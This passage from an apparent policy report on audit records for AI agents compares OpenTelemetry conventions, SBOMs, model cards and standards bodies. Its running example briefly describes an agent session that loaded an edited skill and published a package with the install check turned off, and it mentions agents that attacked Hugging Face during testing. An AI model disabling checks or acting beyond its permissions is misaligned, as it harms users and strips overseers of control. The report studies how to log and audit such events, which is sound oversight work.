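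Operators also have a reason to fix faults in data they use themselves. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, warns that a misnamed field produces zeros on a dashboard without any error message. Someone will eventually notice that a busy AI feature appears to cost nothing. But nobody looks at a daily chart of who approved the changes to an agent's skills, so that field could stay empty for a year before an investigator asked for it.

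### The generative-AI conventions as a test of pace

Groves, an engineer at Datadog, gives a history of the AI conventions up to May 2026. The table combines this history with dates from Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, Wang and Holloran.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | OpenLLMetry, OpenInference and Langtrace each invent their own field names |
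| April 2024 | OpenTelemetry forms a working group for generative AI |
| Mid-2024 | Early versions appear, with little or nothing for tools and agents |
| Early 2025 | None of the large outside libraries has fully adopted the conventions |
| Mid-2025 | Version 1.37 changes how software records conversations and renames the field for the model's provider |
| May 2026 | OpenTelemetry graduates, with the AI conventions still in development |
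| June 2026 | Version 1.42 moves the AI conventions to a separate repository, so they can have their own releases |
| 21 August 2026 | The new repository has no official release |
| 4 December 2026 | Everything in the repository still has the status "Development" |

After two years and eight months of work, there is no stable version. Graduation didn't change this, because it applied to the whole project.

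OpenTelemetry has renamed even fields for basic information. Its *Gen AI* lists `gen_ai.system` as replaced by `gen_ai.provider.name`, and `prompt_tokens` by `input_tokens`. The changes may be continuing in the new repository. In late November the old list still called one field `cache_creation`, but Holloran's December example calls the same count `cache_write`.

Under the transition plan in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, software that already followed version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old fields unless the user switches to the new ones. This protects existing dashboards, but it also keeps the old version in use. Groves reports that in May 2026 even OpenTelemetry's own collection of Python libraries still produced fields derived from version 1.28 by default.

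If S1's harness used the old names and S2's used the new ones, an auditor searching for `gen_ai.provider.name` would find S2 but miss S1 without any warning. Monitoring teams mostly look at recent data and can update their dashboards, but an investigator may need to read a log two years after the harness wrote it. The problem is easy to fix. Each record should include the version of the naming rules it follows, and the standards group should publish a table that maps old names to new ones.

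Claims of compatibility need checking too. In an admittedly subjective ranking of how closely 13 libraries and products followed the conventions, Groves put five in the top group. Two of the others, Langfuse and OpenInference, converted standard field names into their own. Spring AI used the right names but submitted every value as text, including token counts, so the receiving system had to convert them back into numbers. Groves recommends inspecting the raw output or using Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that can check it against the official list of fields. A standard for agent records should have a similar tool from the start.

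The slow pace had some benefits. If OpenTelemetry had frozen the conventions in mid-2024, it would have had a stable format that could barely describe an agent. Waiting also let the group learn from people who were building agents. For example, version 1.38 adopted extensions from Pydantic AI, an agent framework, for recording test results. Groves considers the versions since 1.37 good enough for modern agents and reports that libraries are moving to them quickly. Several frameworks, including Microsoft's, now produce the standard fields without an add-on from another company.

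### What operators did not need

OpenTelemetry standardised data that operators already wanted. A team with a slow payment page needs timings, error messages and the name of the failing service, even if nobody outside the company sees them. For AI features, it also wants token counts, because tokens cost money. It can usually do without the text of every prompt, which OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default.

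Many users, especially companies that handle medical or financial data, would probably not have adopted the conventions voluntarily if the text had been compulsory. Because the field is optional, a company can comply fully with the conventions and still have only the bare spans of S2 to show an auditor.

The conventions let companies keep the text in a separate store and put only a reference to it in the span, as Greptime explains. The store can have its own access rules and deletion date. OpenTelemetry recommends this arrangement for production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic. A company could then give an auditor all the spans and open the text of selected sessions, with digests to show that the text was unchanged.

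Developers who adopted a shared format for their own purposes would probably record the time, model and result of each action. They would have much less reason to record where the log has gaps, which summary replaced the earlier conversation, or who approved an edit to a skill.

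## Adoption by mandate: software bills of materials

A government could require the fields that developers have little reason to record for themselves. The closest precedent is the software bill of materials (SBOM), which US and European authorities have promoted since 2021 and now require in some cases. Tools can produce SBOMs for almost any project, but researchers who checked these files found serious gaps in them.

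### What an SBOM contains

Most programs consist largely of components that other people wrote. This could be the main part of an SBOM for an invented scheduling app that a supplier sells to hospitals:

| Component | Version | Supplier | Identifier | Needed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| web-form | 4.1.0 | Form Project | pkg:npm/web-form@4.1.0 | The app |
| image-reader | 2.3.1 | Pixel Labs | pkg:npm/image-reader@2.3.1 | The app |
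| unzip-lite | 1.0.7 | Unknown | pkg:npm/unzip-lite@1.0.7 | image-reader |

The file also lists its own author and date. The app's developers chose the first two components. The third is a transitive dependency, included because image-reader needs it, and the developers may never have heard of it.

Suppose someone finds a serious flaw in unzip-lite 1.0.7. A hospital with SBOMs for 500 products can search them for the component's identifier and learn within seconds which products contain it. Without SBOMs, the hospital would have to ask every supplier, and some of them wouldn't know. Many organisations had this problem in December 2021, after a severe flaw was disclosed in Log4j, a logging component buried in many Java programs.

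### The rules in December 2026

Executive Order 14028, from May 2021, required the US Department of Commerce to define what an SBOM should contain. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, published *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) in response. It set seven fields: supplier, component name, version, another unique identifier, relationship to other components, the SBOM's author, and a timestamp.

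The White House budget office also issued two memoranda requiring federal agencies to get a self-attestation from suppliers before using certain software, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). In this standard form, the supplier declared that it followed secure practices but didn't list the software's components. The office's director withdrew both memoranda in January 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, calls the old process "unproven and burdensome" and says it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies can still require SBOMs in their contracts.

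*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in 13 other countries, replaced the 2021 list in July. It has 17 fields, and the ten new ones include a digest of each component, its licence, the author's signature, and the name and version of the tool that made the file.

| Rule | What it asks for | Position in December 2026 |
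|---|---|---|
| Budget office memoranda | A supplier's declaration of secure practices | Withdrawn in January 2026 |
| US agencies' contracts | An SBOM, if the agency wants one | Each agency decides |
| CISA's minimum elements | 17 fields | Current, but creates no new requirements |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) device rule | An SBOM with an application to sell a medical device that can connect to the internet | In force since March 2023 |
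| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An SBOM in the technical documentation of products with digital elements | Passed in 2024; applies from December 2027 |

Suppliers to the US government used to face uniform requirements, but these now vary by agency, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Some programmes have extensive requirements. Contractors for the Golden Dome missile defence programme, for instance, will have to document components throughout their supply chain, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025).

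### How good the files are

*Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 GitHub-generated SBOMs, covering 1,000 popular projects in each of ten programming languages. None of them named the suppliers, so none met the 2021 minimum. Most other fields were complete. The main exception was the version field, which was filled in for every top-level component in 98.8% of the files for Swift projects but only 29.9% of those for Python projects.

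When GitHub's tool didn't know a component's version, it left out everything beneath that component, so the version data for components further down only appeared perfect. If the tool had lacked the version of image-reader, the hospital's list would have omitted unzip-lite, and the statistics for transitive dependencies would still have shown 100%.

*Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three popular tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. It compared each SBOM with the project's lock file, where a package manager records the exact version of every component it selected. The table shows the average share of those components that each tool listed.

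| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

The JavaScript figures are low mostly because the tools differ in which dependencies they list. Syft and Trivy leave out development dependencies, which programmers use to build or test a program but don't ship with it. That is reasonable for a customer who wants to know what is in the product, but Syft leaves them out for projects that use one JavaScript package manager and includes them for projects that use two others. An attacker can also get into a product through its build tools, so a customer might want the development dependencies listed too.

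Prado and colleagues then removed the lock files, which many projects don't publish. Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs, with no error or warning.

The largest study, *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers 55,444 SBOMs from six tools and 3,287 projects. It measured how far pairs of tools agreed on which packages a project contained. In October 2024, average agreement was 7.8% for C and C++, 10.1% for Python and 12.8% for Java. A year later, with updated tools, it was slightly lower in every case. The new versions agreed with the old versions of the same tools on only about half of the packages, so updating a tool can produce a very different list for the same code.

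Low agreement could mean that one tool is right and the others are wrong, so Wang and colleagues built a reference list for 100 Python projects by reading the code and checking packages by hand. The best tool found 58.5% of the packages, but on only 36 of the projects. Another tool, scancode, found none. Half of its files listed only the project itself, and the rest listed only scancode.

*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025), however, reports that Syft and Trivy produced identical component lists for every project tested when given lock files from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects. The lists also matched the lock files exactly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the disagreements in earlier studies came from ambiguous input, not from the tools.

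That is only partly right. Good input removes the guesswork about versions, but Prado and colleagues also supplied lock files, and two of their three tools still missed more than half of the JavaScript components. Zhou and colleagues hadn't tested JavaScript. They found perfect agreement on Rust, but the slightly newer version of Trivy that Prado and colleagues used missed about 16% of Rust components. Someone still has to decide what counts as a component, and *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) questions whether there is any agreement on that.

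All of these researchers ran tools on public code. A supplier that knows its own product might do better, so the figures don't measure what hospitals or government agencies receive.

### What went wrong

The lack of agreed meanings seems to have done more damage than the existence of two competing formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from OWASP. Having two formats has caused some trouble. One GitHub tool takes its data from a different source for each format, so its agreement with Syft on C and C++ projects was 32% in SPDX and 9% in CycloneDX. But in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, Syft and Trivy put the same content in both formats, and CISA tells organisations to accept either.

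Tools can give the same component different names. Prado and colleagues describe a project in which two of the three tools reported a component as `react-dom` and the third reported it as `@hot-loader/react-dom`. In another project, the three tools identified the same component by a commit, a web address and a version number, respectively. A hospital that searched for one form would miss the others. CISA concedes that there is no universal solution yet. The problem also affects regulated industries. MITRE's *Considerations for Managing Challenges in Software Bill of Materials* (2026) draws on discussions with medical device makers about inconsistent data.

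Passing a format's own checks is weak evidence that an SBOM is complete. CycloneDX requires only two fields, the format's name and version, so an SBOM with no components can be valid. Wang and colleagues found that all six tools they studied filled in every field the formats require, and they call this an "illusion of completeness".

Suppliers have also worried about disclosure, since attackers could use an SBOM to find outdated components to target, and competitors could use it to learn how a product is built. CISA lets suppliers restrict who receives the file and withhold some details, as long as they say they have withheld them. A customer may then treat the SBOM as incomplete. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require manufacturers to publish their SBOMs.

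### Do recipients use them?

The survey evidence is thin. Wang and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organisations were implementing or planning an SBOM strategy, but this doesn't show that they read the files. *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders* (2023), which surveyed 138 practitioners, describes SBOMs as an early technology that organisations have not yet adopted adequately.

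The missing suppliers are indirect evidence that few recipients relied on that field. Otherwise, recipients would presumably have complained long before researchers found it empty in 10,000 files, five years after the government asked for it. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs, described the original problem in SC Media's *Challenges remain in SBOM adoption*: "No one was asking for it so no one was supplying it". A mandate can fix the supply, but the resulting files may satisfy the rule without anyone opening them. One practitioner quoted in *SBOM Regs Rolled Back* says the earlier US rules had turned into "compliance-by-paperwork".

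Recipients who do use SBOMs get many false alarms. Zhou and colleagues hand-checked 113 warnings that two scanners had produced from accurate SBOMs of 16 projects, and found that only nine were real. The flawed components were present, but in most false alarms the program never used the flawed part. Checking which functions each program called reduced the warnings to 42 and kept all nine real ones. The sample is small, so the 92% false-alarm rate is only a rough guide.

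Defenders of SBOMs reasonably answer much of this criticism by arguing that a hospital needs a short list of products to investigate when a new flaw appears, and that an imperfect list is better than calling 500 suppliers. CISA says SBOMs significantly improve response times, though it gives no figures. Suppliers can also reduce false alarms by publishing a separate statement that a flaw doesn't affect their product. TechTarget's *U.S. Army, Lockheed Martin detail SBOM progress* reports that large enterprises were asking for SBOMs and that suppliers such as Splunk were regularly delivering them, despite the unclear rules.

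The reply works when the search finds something, but it is much weaker when the search finds nothing. CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect a product if the SBOM doesn't list the flawed component. That conclusion would often be unsafe for build tools with Syft's JavaScript files, and it would be worthless with an empty SBOM. CISA also says that recipients can now expect SBOM data to be accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the October 2025 retest.

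### Lessons for a mandate on agent records

The supplier's name proved harder to record than it looked in 2021. The term was ambiguous, because a component's author and its distributor can both seem to be the supplier, and CISA has now replaced it with "component producer". The field was also hard to fill in automatically. Wang and colleagues verified the supplier of 513 out of 660 packages, but only by querying outside databases and checking unclear cases by hand. Microsoft's tool filled in the field for 62% of Python packages, but its accuracy was under 10% on the hand-checked projects.

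A mandate for agent records should therefore begin with a few fields that a harness already has and an outsider can test, such as the session identifier, the model, the time of each action and the digest of each skill loaded. The name of the person who approved a change is more like the supplier's name in a software bill of materials, because auditors badly want it but the harness often can't determine it. A regulator could still require that field, but it should first ask several developers to fill it in for real sessions and see whether they interpret it the same way.

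The rule also has to define which sessions it covers. A developer might leave out test runs in good faith because no customer uses them, which is also why Syft leaves out development dependencies. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so a rule limited to agents in commercial use would not have covered any of the incident.

CISA's treatment of blank fields is worth copying. The 2021 version called for authors to identify what they didn't know. The new one also requires them to say whether a missing value is unknown or withheld. An auditor reading the partial copy of S2 needs the same distinction, because they can request a withheld passage but not one that was never recorded.

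Mandated records are useful only if someone uses them. The FDA receives an SBOM while it is deciding whether to allow a device on the market, so its reviewers have a reason to open the file. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the file could stay in the manufacturer's documentation until an authority asks for it. A mandate for agent records could name an assessor and require regular drills. For example, twice a year the assessor could pick the digest of one skill, such as b71c, and give the developer a day to list every session that loaded the skill and every package those sessions published. SBOMs let people quickly answer the equivalent question about software components. A drill would expose missing fields before an incident did, and it would cost far less than a full audit.

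For SBOMs, help with compliance arrived late. SPDX (2023) had a first draft of its guide to NTIA's fields in March 2023, 20 months after NTIA published them. In November 2024, CISA and Carnegie Mellon University were only starting to study why tools disagreed, according to Livesay's *CISA, Carnegie Mellon launch SBOM harmonization project comparing transparency processes* (2024). Tools for checking SBOMs were also weak. *A Landscape Study of Open Source and Proprietary Tools* (2024) found 14 that assessed SBOM quality, but nine of them checked only whether the file followed the format, a check that an empty list can pass.

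A regulator should publish a better checking tool and a set of test sessions with known correct records well before its deadline. In one session the agent might edit a skill and then load it, in another its container might reset, and in a third the harness might block a tool call. Developers would run these sessions on their own harnesses and compare their logs with the correct records. Prado and colleagues plan something similar for SBOM tools, using the discrepancies they found as test cases. Developers should repeat the tests with every major version of a harness, given how much SBOM tools changed in a year.

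### SBOMs for AI

Governments have started to extend SBOMs to AI. In May 2026 CISA and its G7 partners published minimum elements for an AI SBOM. According to CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026), the list is voluntary and covers models, datasets, software components, providers and licences. CISA's general SBOM list from July also applies to AI software but adds no fields for AI. It mentions model cards as a possible source of further information.

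An AI SBOM for the company's coding agent might tell the auditor which model S2 used and what data went into it. The SBOM would be more useful if each session log included the digest of the version that was current when the session began.

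## Documentation by template: model cards

The model cards that CISA mentions are short public documents describing a model's uses, tests and limits. Developers adopted them widely without any law requiring it, but the shared template has done little to make different developers' claims comparable.

### The original template

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a document of one or two pages with nine sections. One of its sample cards describes a program that detects smiles in photos.

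| Section | Content of the smile detector's card |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developers, date, version and type of model |
| Intended use | Fun uses, such as adding cartoon smiles to photos; not for judging emotions |
| Factors | Gender and age group |
| Metrics | Four error rates |
| Evaluation data | Part of a public collection of celebrity photos |
| Training data | Another part of the same collection |
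| Quantitative analyses | Error rates for each group |
| Ethical considerations | The photos show public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | The tests don't cover race or skin type |

Model cards were mainly meant to report results for separate groups of people, because an average can hide poor performance for some of them. The sample card shows, for example, that many of the older men the program labelled as smiling were not smiling.

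A smile detector does one thing, so it is fairly obvious how to test it. The developer of a general-purpose model has thousands of possible tests to choose from, because the model can write code, answer medical questions and operate a browser.

Model cards have since developed in two directions. On Hugging Face, a card is the page that describes a model, and may be only a few lines long. Leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, which can exceed a hundred pages and report tests of a model's abilities, its usefulness to attackers and its tendency to misbehave.

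### What developers fill in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of short cards, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It examined 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. About 43% had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program searched the cards for keywords to identify their sections.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
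|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Completed sections were not always informative. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections had sentences about results, though the method may have missed results in tables. Training software had generated about 85% of the environmental sections. This is encouraging for agent records, because a harness could fill in many of the fields an auditor needs without relying on people to do it.

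In a newer check of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90%. The small sample and different criteria make it hard to tell how much of this large apparent improvement is real. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why the model produces its answers. The original template mentioned this only as a possible extra.

The best-known measure of transparency among large developers is an annual index, most recently *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It scores companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the computing power used in training, and counts public information wherever it appears, not just in model cards.

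| Edition | Average score | Top score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected public information about 10 companies |
| 2024 | 58 | 85 | 14 companies submitted reports, which could include new disclosures |
| 2025 | 41 | 95 | New indicators and 13 companies, some assessed for the first time |

The changes in method make the averages hard to compare. The rise in 2024 came largely from information that companies disclosed for the index itself. In 2025 the researchers also set stricter criteria for several indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some of the decline reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs had published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but didn't in 2025, though it was still among the three highest scorers.

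Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. They tended to publish test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a good score comes from training on the answers.

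In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents, including Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent. They found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). Among fields related to safety, they found nothing for 135 of 240 (56%). The index's website, AI Agent Index, reports that 25 of the agents had no published results from internal safety tests and 23 had no third-party testing. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

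An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about safety. The two editions used different rules for choosing agents, so comparing them doesn't show whether disclosure improved.

Only four of the 30 agents had a system card of their own. Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers focus on the underlying model and disclose little or nothing about the safety of the agent built on it. In the running example, Monday's edit to the "release" skill changed what the agent did, but a system card for the model would have stayed the same.

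### Why the claims are hard to compare

Mitchell and colleagues made the template flexible so that developers could adapt its sections to each model and audience. They warned that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results. They recommended using cards alongside other checks, such as third-party audits.

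Suppose two suppliers of coding agents both report that their agent "asks before risky actions in 98% of cases". One supplier ran 50 of its own tasks using the harness that customers get. The other tested the model with a different harness, counted individual actions instead of tasks, and didn't treat deleting a file as risky. Both statements could be true and appear under the same heading, but a customer couldn't use them to choose the safer agent. If the cards describe the tests in free text, or not at all, a simple program couldn't detect these differences.

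Even a score on a public test can mislead. Zhao and colleagues reran their benchmark, which tests methods of detecting agents with more permissions than their task needs. One set of rules scored 0.654 out of 1, not much more than the 0.601 that a method gets by flagging every agent. The rules' score also varied from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on the source of the test cases. A developer who could choose what to put on a card might report only the 0.961.

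The original template has no required fields, so an empty section isn't an error. It also doesn't provide for anyone to check a card before publication. SBOMs at least had a list of minimum fields and some weak checking tools.

Developers also lose little by leaving gaps. In the 2025 transparency index, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the range. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to aim for a high one. That seems plausible, although Meta's score still fell from 60 to 31 in a year, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

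It is also uncertain whether a good card increases a model's downloads. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared their downloads with those of similar models. Weekly downloads rose by 29% in a batch of 16 models, but the other 26 did no better than the comparison group. The Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch.

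### The case for cards

Each of those 42 cards took about 40 minutes to write, which is trivial compared with the work of training most models. Cards are also public, so a customer, journalist or rival developer can read one without negotiating access, whereas METR had to negotiate access with four companies.

A public template also helps outsiders show what information is missing. Staufer and colleagues could count the missing safety information because they had first listed what they expected to find. AI21 Labs' earlier disclosures made it obvious that the company had stopped publishing its energy use. A company can't easily deny such gaps, though neither index could force it to fill them.

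Writing documentation may improve a company's own decisions too. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) argue in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* that staff often behave differently when they expect outsiders to see their decisions. They offer no measurements, but the argument is reasonable. A team that has to describe its tests in public may notice an embarrassing omission while it still has time to run another test.

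### Two firmer templates

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form. Companies that sign the code's transparency chapter agree to complete the form and keep it up to date. It covers the model's architecture, size, training data, computing power and energy use, among other things. The form marks which items are for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on the model. The authorities receive their items on request. The code encourages companies to consider publishing some of the information but doesn't require it.

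Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires providers to document their models and provides for fines. The form therefore has both required fields and a possible penalty, but the public can't see the answers. The form also describes the model, so an auditor couldn't use it to find out which harness or skills an agent used. For the most capable models, detailed safety results go into a separate report to the AI Office.

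Companies that signed the code scored slightly higher than others in the 2025 transparency index, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. Companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign, so the higher scores don't show that the code made them more open.

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 300-1, a draft template by Amironesei and Dunietz for public documents about datasets and models. NIST's earlier *Extended Outline* (2025) had asked reviewers which parts should be required. The draft requires very little. Its basic model template makes only the identifying details compulsory, so a document that gave just a model's name and version, with no evaluation, could conform.

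Organisations can write stricter profiles of the template. The draft's default profile for models requires a description, a version number for the document and, in many cases, the licence. It recommends an evaluation section but does not require one. The default profile for datasets requires a description of how the provider checked the data if the dataset has a defined use, and it is hard to see why the rule for models should be looser.

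The draft improves on the original card. Anyone who claims to follow it must say whether they mean the basic template or a particular profile, so a customer could demand the same profile from every supplier. It also recommends a machine-readable version, which would let a program find empty fields but not check whether the contents were true.

| | Original model card | EU form | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|---|
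| Main readers | The public | Authorities and companies building on the model | The public |
| Required content | None | All applicable items | Identifying details; profiles can add more |
| Test results | Chosen by the developer | Mainly in a separate report, for the most capable models | Optional in the basic template, recommended in the default profile |
| An agent's harness, skills and approvals | Not covered | Not covered | Left to future work |
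| Consequence of a gap | None | Possible fine | Document may not conform |

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, had asked NIST for clearer guidance on documenting whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. Amironesei and Dunietz postponed that guidance because they consider existing practice less mature. They also found no principled way to include some components, such as filters on a model's output, while excluding others.

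That is a fair reason for caution in a general standard, but the draft leaves out most of what distinguishes an agent from a model. Zhao and colleagues point out that it has no defined field for approval steps or for the rules that determine whether an agent's proposed action goes ahead. Profiles can add fields, so somebody could write one for agents without waiting for NIST. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 16 September and says the next revision may be final.

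### Publishing the claim and keeping the evidence

Amironesei and Dunietz expect companies' internal documentation to be fuller than what they publish, and the EU form sorts its items by intended reader. Agent records need a similar division. The company in the running example could publish a short agent card that identifies the agent, describes its permissions and summarises its tests. It would keep the trajectories, change records and full test logs for people authorised to inspect them.

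The card should link each claim to the records that would settle it. Zhao and colleagues recommend that operators put every public claim into auditable form before publishing it, and keep the completed worksheet with the claim. For the "release" agent, the links might look like this:

| Claim on the public card | Records kept for inspection | What an auditor would find |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent in use is the one described here." | Model, harness and skill versions in each session log | The card lists the skill with digest 3f9a, but S2 loaded b71c |
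| "A person approves every change to a skill." | Change records and the code host's record of approvals | The maintainer approved the whole commit containing Monday's edit |
| "The agent runs the install check before every release." | Session logs and the package registry's list of releases | S2 published a package with the check turned off |

S2 contradicts the claims about the agent's version and the install check. Whether Monday's edit had the required approval depends on the company's policy. It did if accepting a commit counts as approving everything in it, but not if each skill change needs separate approval. The company should publish the policy beside the claim, because customers would probably assume the stricter meaning.

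These links can be useful even if the public never sees the records. A customer could ask an auditor to check one claim, and the auditor would know which records to request. If the company refused to provide them or had never kept them, the auditor could report which claim remained unsupported.

The evidence for a card's claims also has to last as long as the claims do. A card can stay online years after a harness such as Claude Code has deleted its transcripts. The EU code tells signatories to keep old versions of their model documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market. Keeping every trajectory that long would be expensive and bad for privacy. A company could instead put a date range on each claim, keep the records needed to check it for a stated period, and mark the claim as no longer checkable once it deletes them.

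## Choosing a standards body and giving developers reasons to comply

Auditors can compare the evidence behind two companies' claims only if both companies keep it in a similar way, so somebody has to write a shared standard. Seven organisations are plausible candidates, and each has already started part of the work.

### Where a standard could come from

The speeds in this table are rough.

| Body | Who decides | Usual speed | Cost to read | Legal force |
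|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Native Computing Foundation, host of OpenTelemetry | Each project's maintainers; OpenTelemetry's contributors elect its governance committee | Frequent releases, but years to a stable version | Free | None |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Each project's maintainers; member companies control the foundation's budget | Months between releases | Free | None |
| IETF | No formal votes; participants seek "rough consensus" and a steering group approves the result | Often two to four years | Free | None, unless a law or contract cites the standard |
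| ISO/IEC's AI committee | National standards bodies, with one vote each | About three years | Usually €100–200 | None, unless a law or contract cites the standard |
| JTC 21, the European AI committee | National standards bodies | Three years or more | Similar to ISO/IEC | A presumption of conformity, if the European Commission accepts the standard |
| NIST | NIST itself, after public comment | Months to two years | Free | None, unless a law or contract cites the guidance |
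| OWASP | The volunteers who lead each project | Months to a year or so | Free | None |

The Agentic AI Foundation is well placed to set logging rules because it hosts both Agent Skills and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (Duraphe, 2026) explains that MCP has no built-in standard for tracing or logging. MCP's July release gave companies central control over which systems an agent may reach. The foundation's maintainers could add rules for logging each time an agent loads a skill or calls a tool, since they already define how agents do both.

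The formats by Sharif and by Birkholz and colleagues are individual Internet-Drafts, which have no standing as IETF standards. Anyone can upload one, and it expires after six months unless its author updates it. A working-group draft has more support, because a group of participants has agreed to develop it, but it is still unfinished. One such draft, from September 2026, covers the identity of AI agents and includes seven minimum fields for audit records. Zhao and colleagues point out that these fields include the action an agent requested but not the arguments that determine what that action does. A record of S2 could therefore show that the agent ran a command but omit the part that turned off the install check. OWASP's list of the top ten risks for agents does ask companies to log such arguments.

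The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, is finishing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging by AI systems. The project began in March 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI 24970*. National bodies voted on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) between November 2025 and February 2026, and the text had reached the final-draft stage in late August. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, summarises the earlier draft, which covers when a system should log, what kinds of information to include (such as errors, times and component identifiers), and who may read the logs. The draft doesn't impose a fixed schema, but an annex offers a sample structure that companies can adapt.

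JTC 21 belongs to the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. In May 2026 it sent its own logging draft, prEN 18229-1, to national bodies in 34 countries for comment. References to ISO/IEC 24970 in that draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), make parts of the international text binding on anyone who follows the European one. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) describes this as a deliberate division of labour, in which the international standard supplies the technical content and the European standard connects it to the AI Act.

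Price is a small obstacle for developers, though a larger one for volunteers. The German standards body DIN (2025) sells the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 from €105.20, and ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for a related standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025). Copyright is probably the bigger problem, because an open-source project can't just copy the requirements into its own documentation.

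NIST started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three aims: supporting industry-led standards, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agent security and identity. Identity has had much of the attention since then. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how to identify agents and control what they may do. Because the initiative emphasizes industry-led standards, NIST seems more likely to publish guidance and tests than its own log format.

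### What Article 12 requires

Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards, as the European Ombudsman explains. Article 12 of the AI Act follows this approach. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation.

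The article does not specify a format for agent logs. It lists required fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These systems must record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July, partly because the standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by then won't have to comply unless their design changes significantly.

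Article 12 gives change records a fairly firm basis. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose (full definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*). The European draft has a section on events that could indicate such a change. If the agent with the "release" skill were a high-risk system, an edit that removed a safety check might count as a substantial modification, and a record like chg-17 would be the obvious evidence of it.

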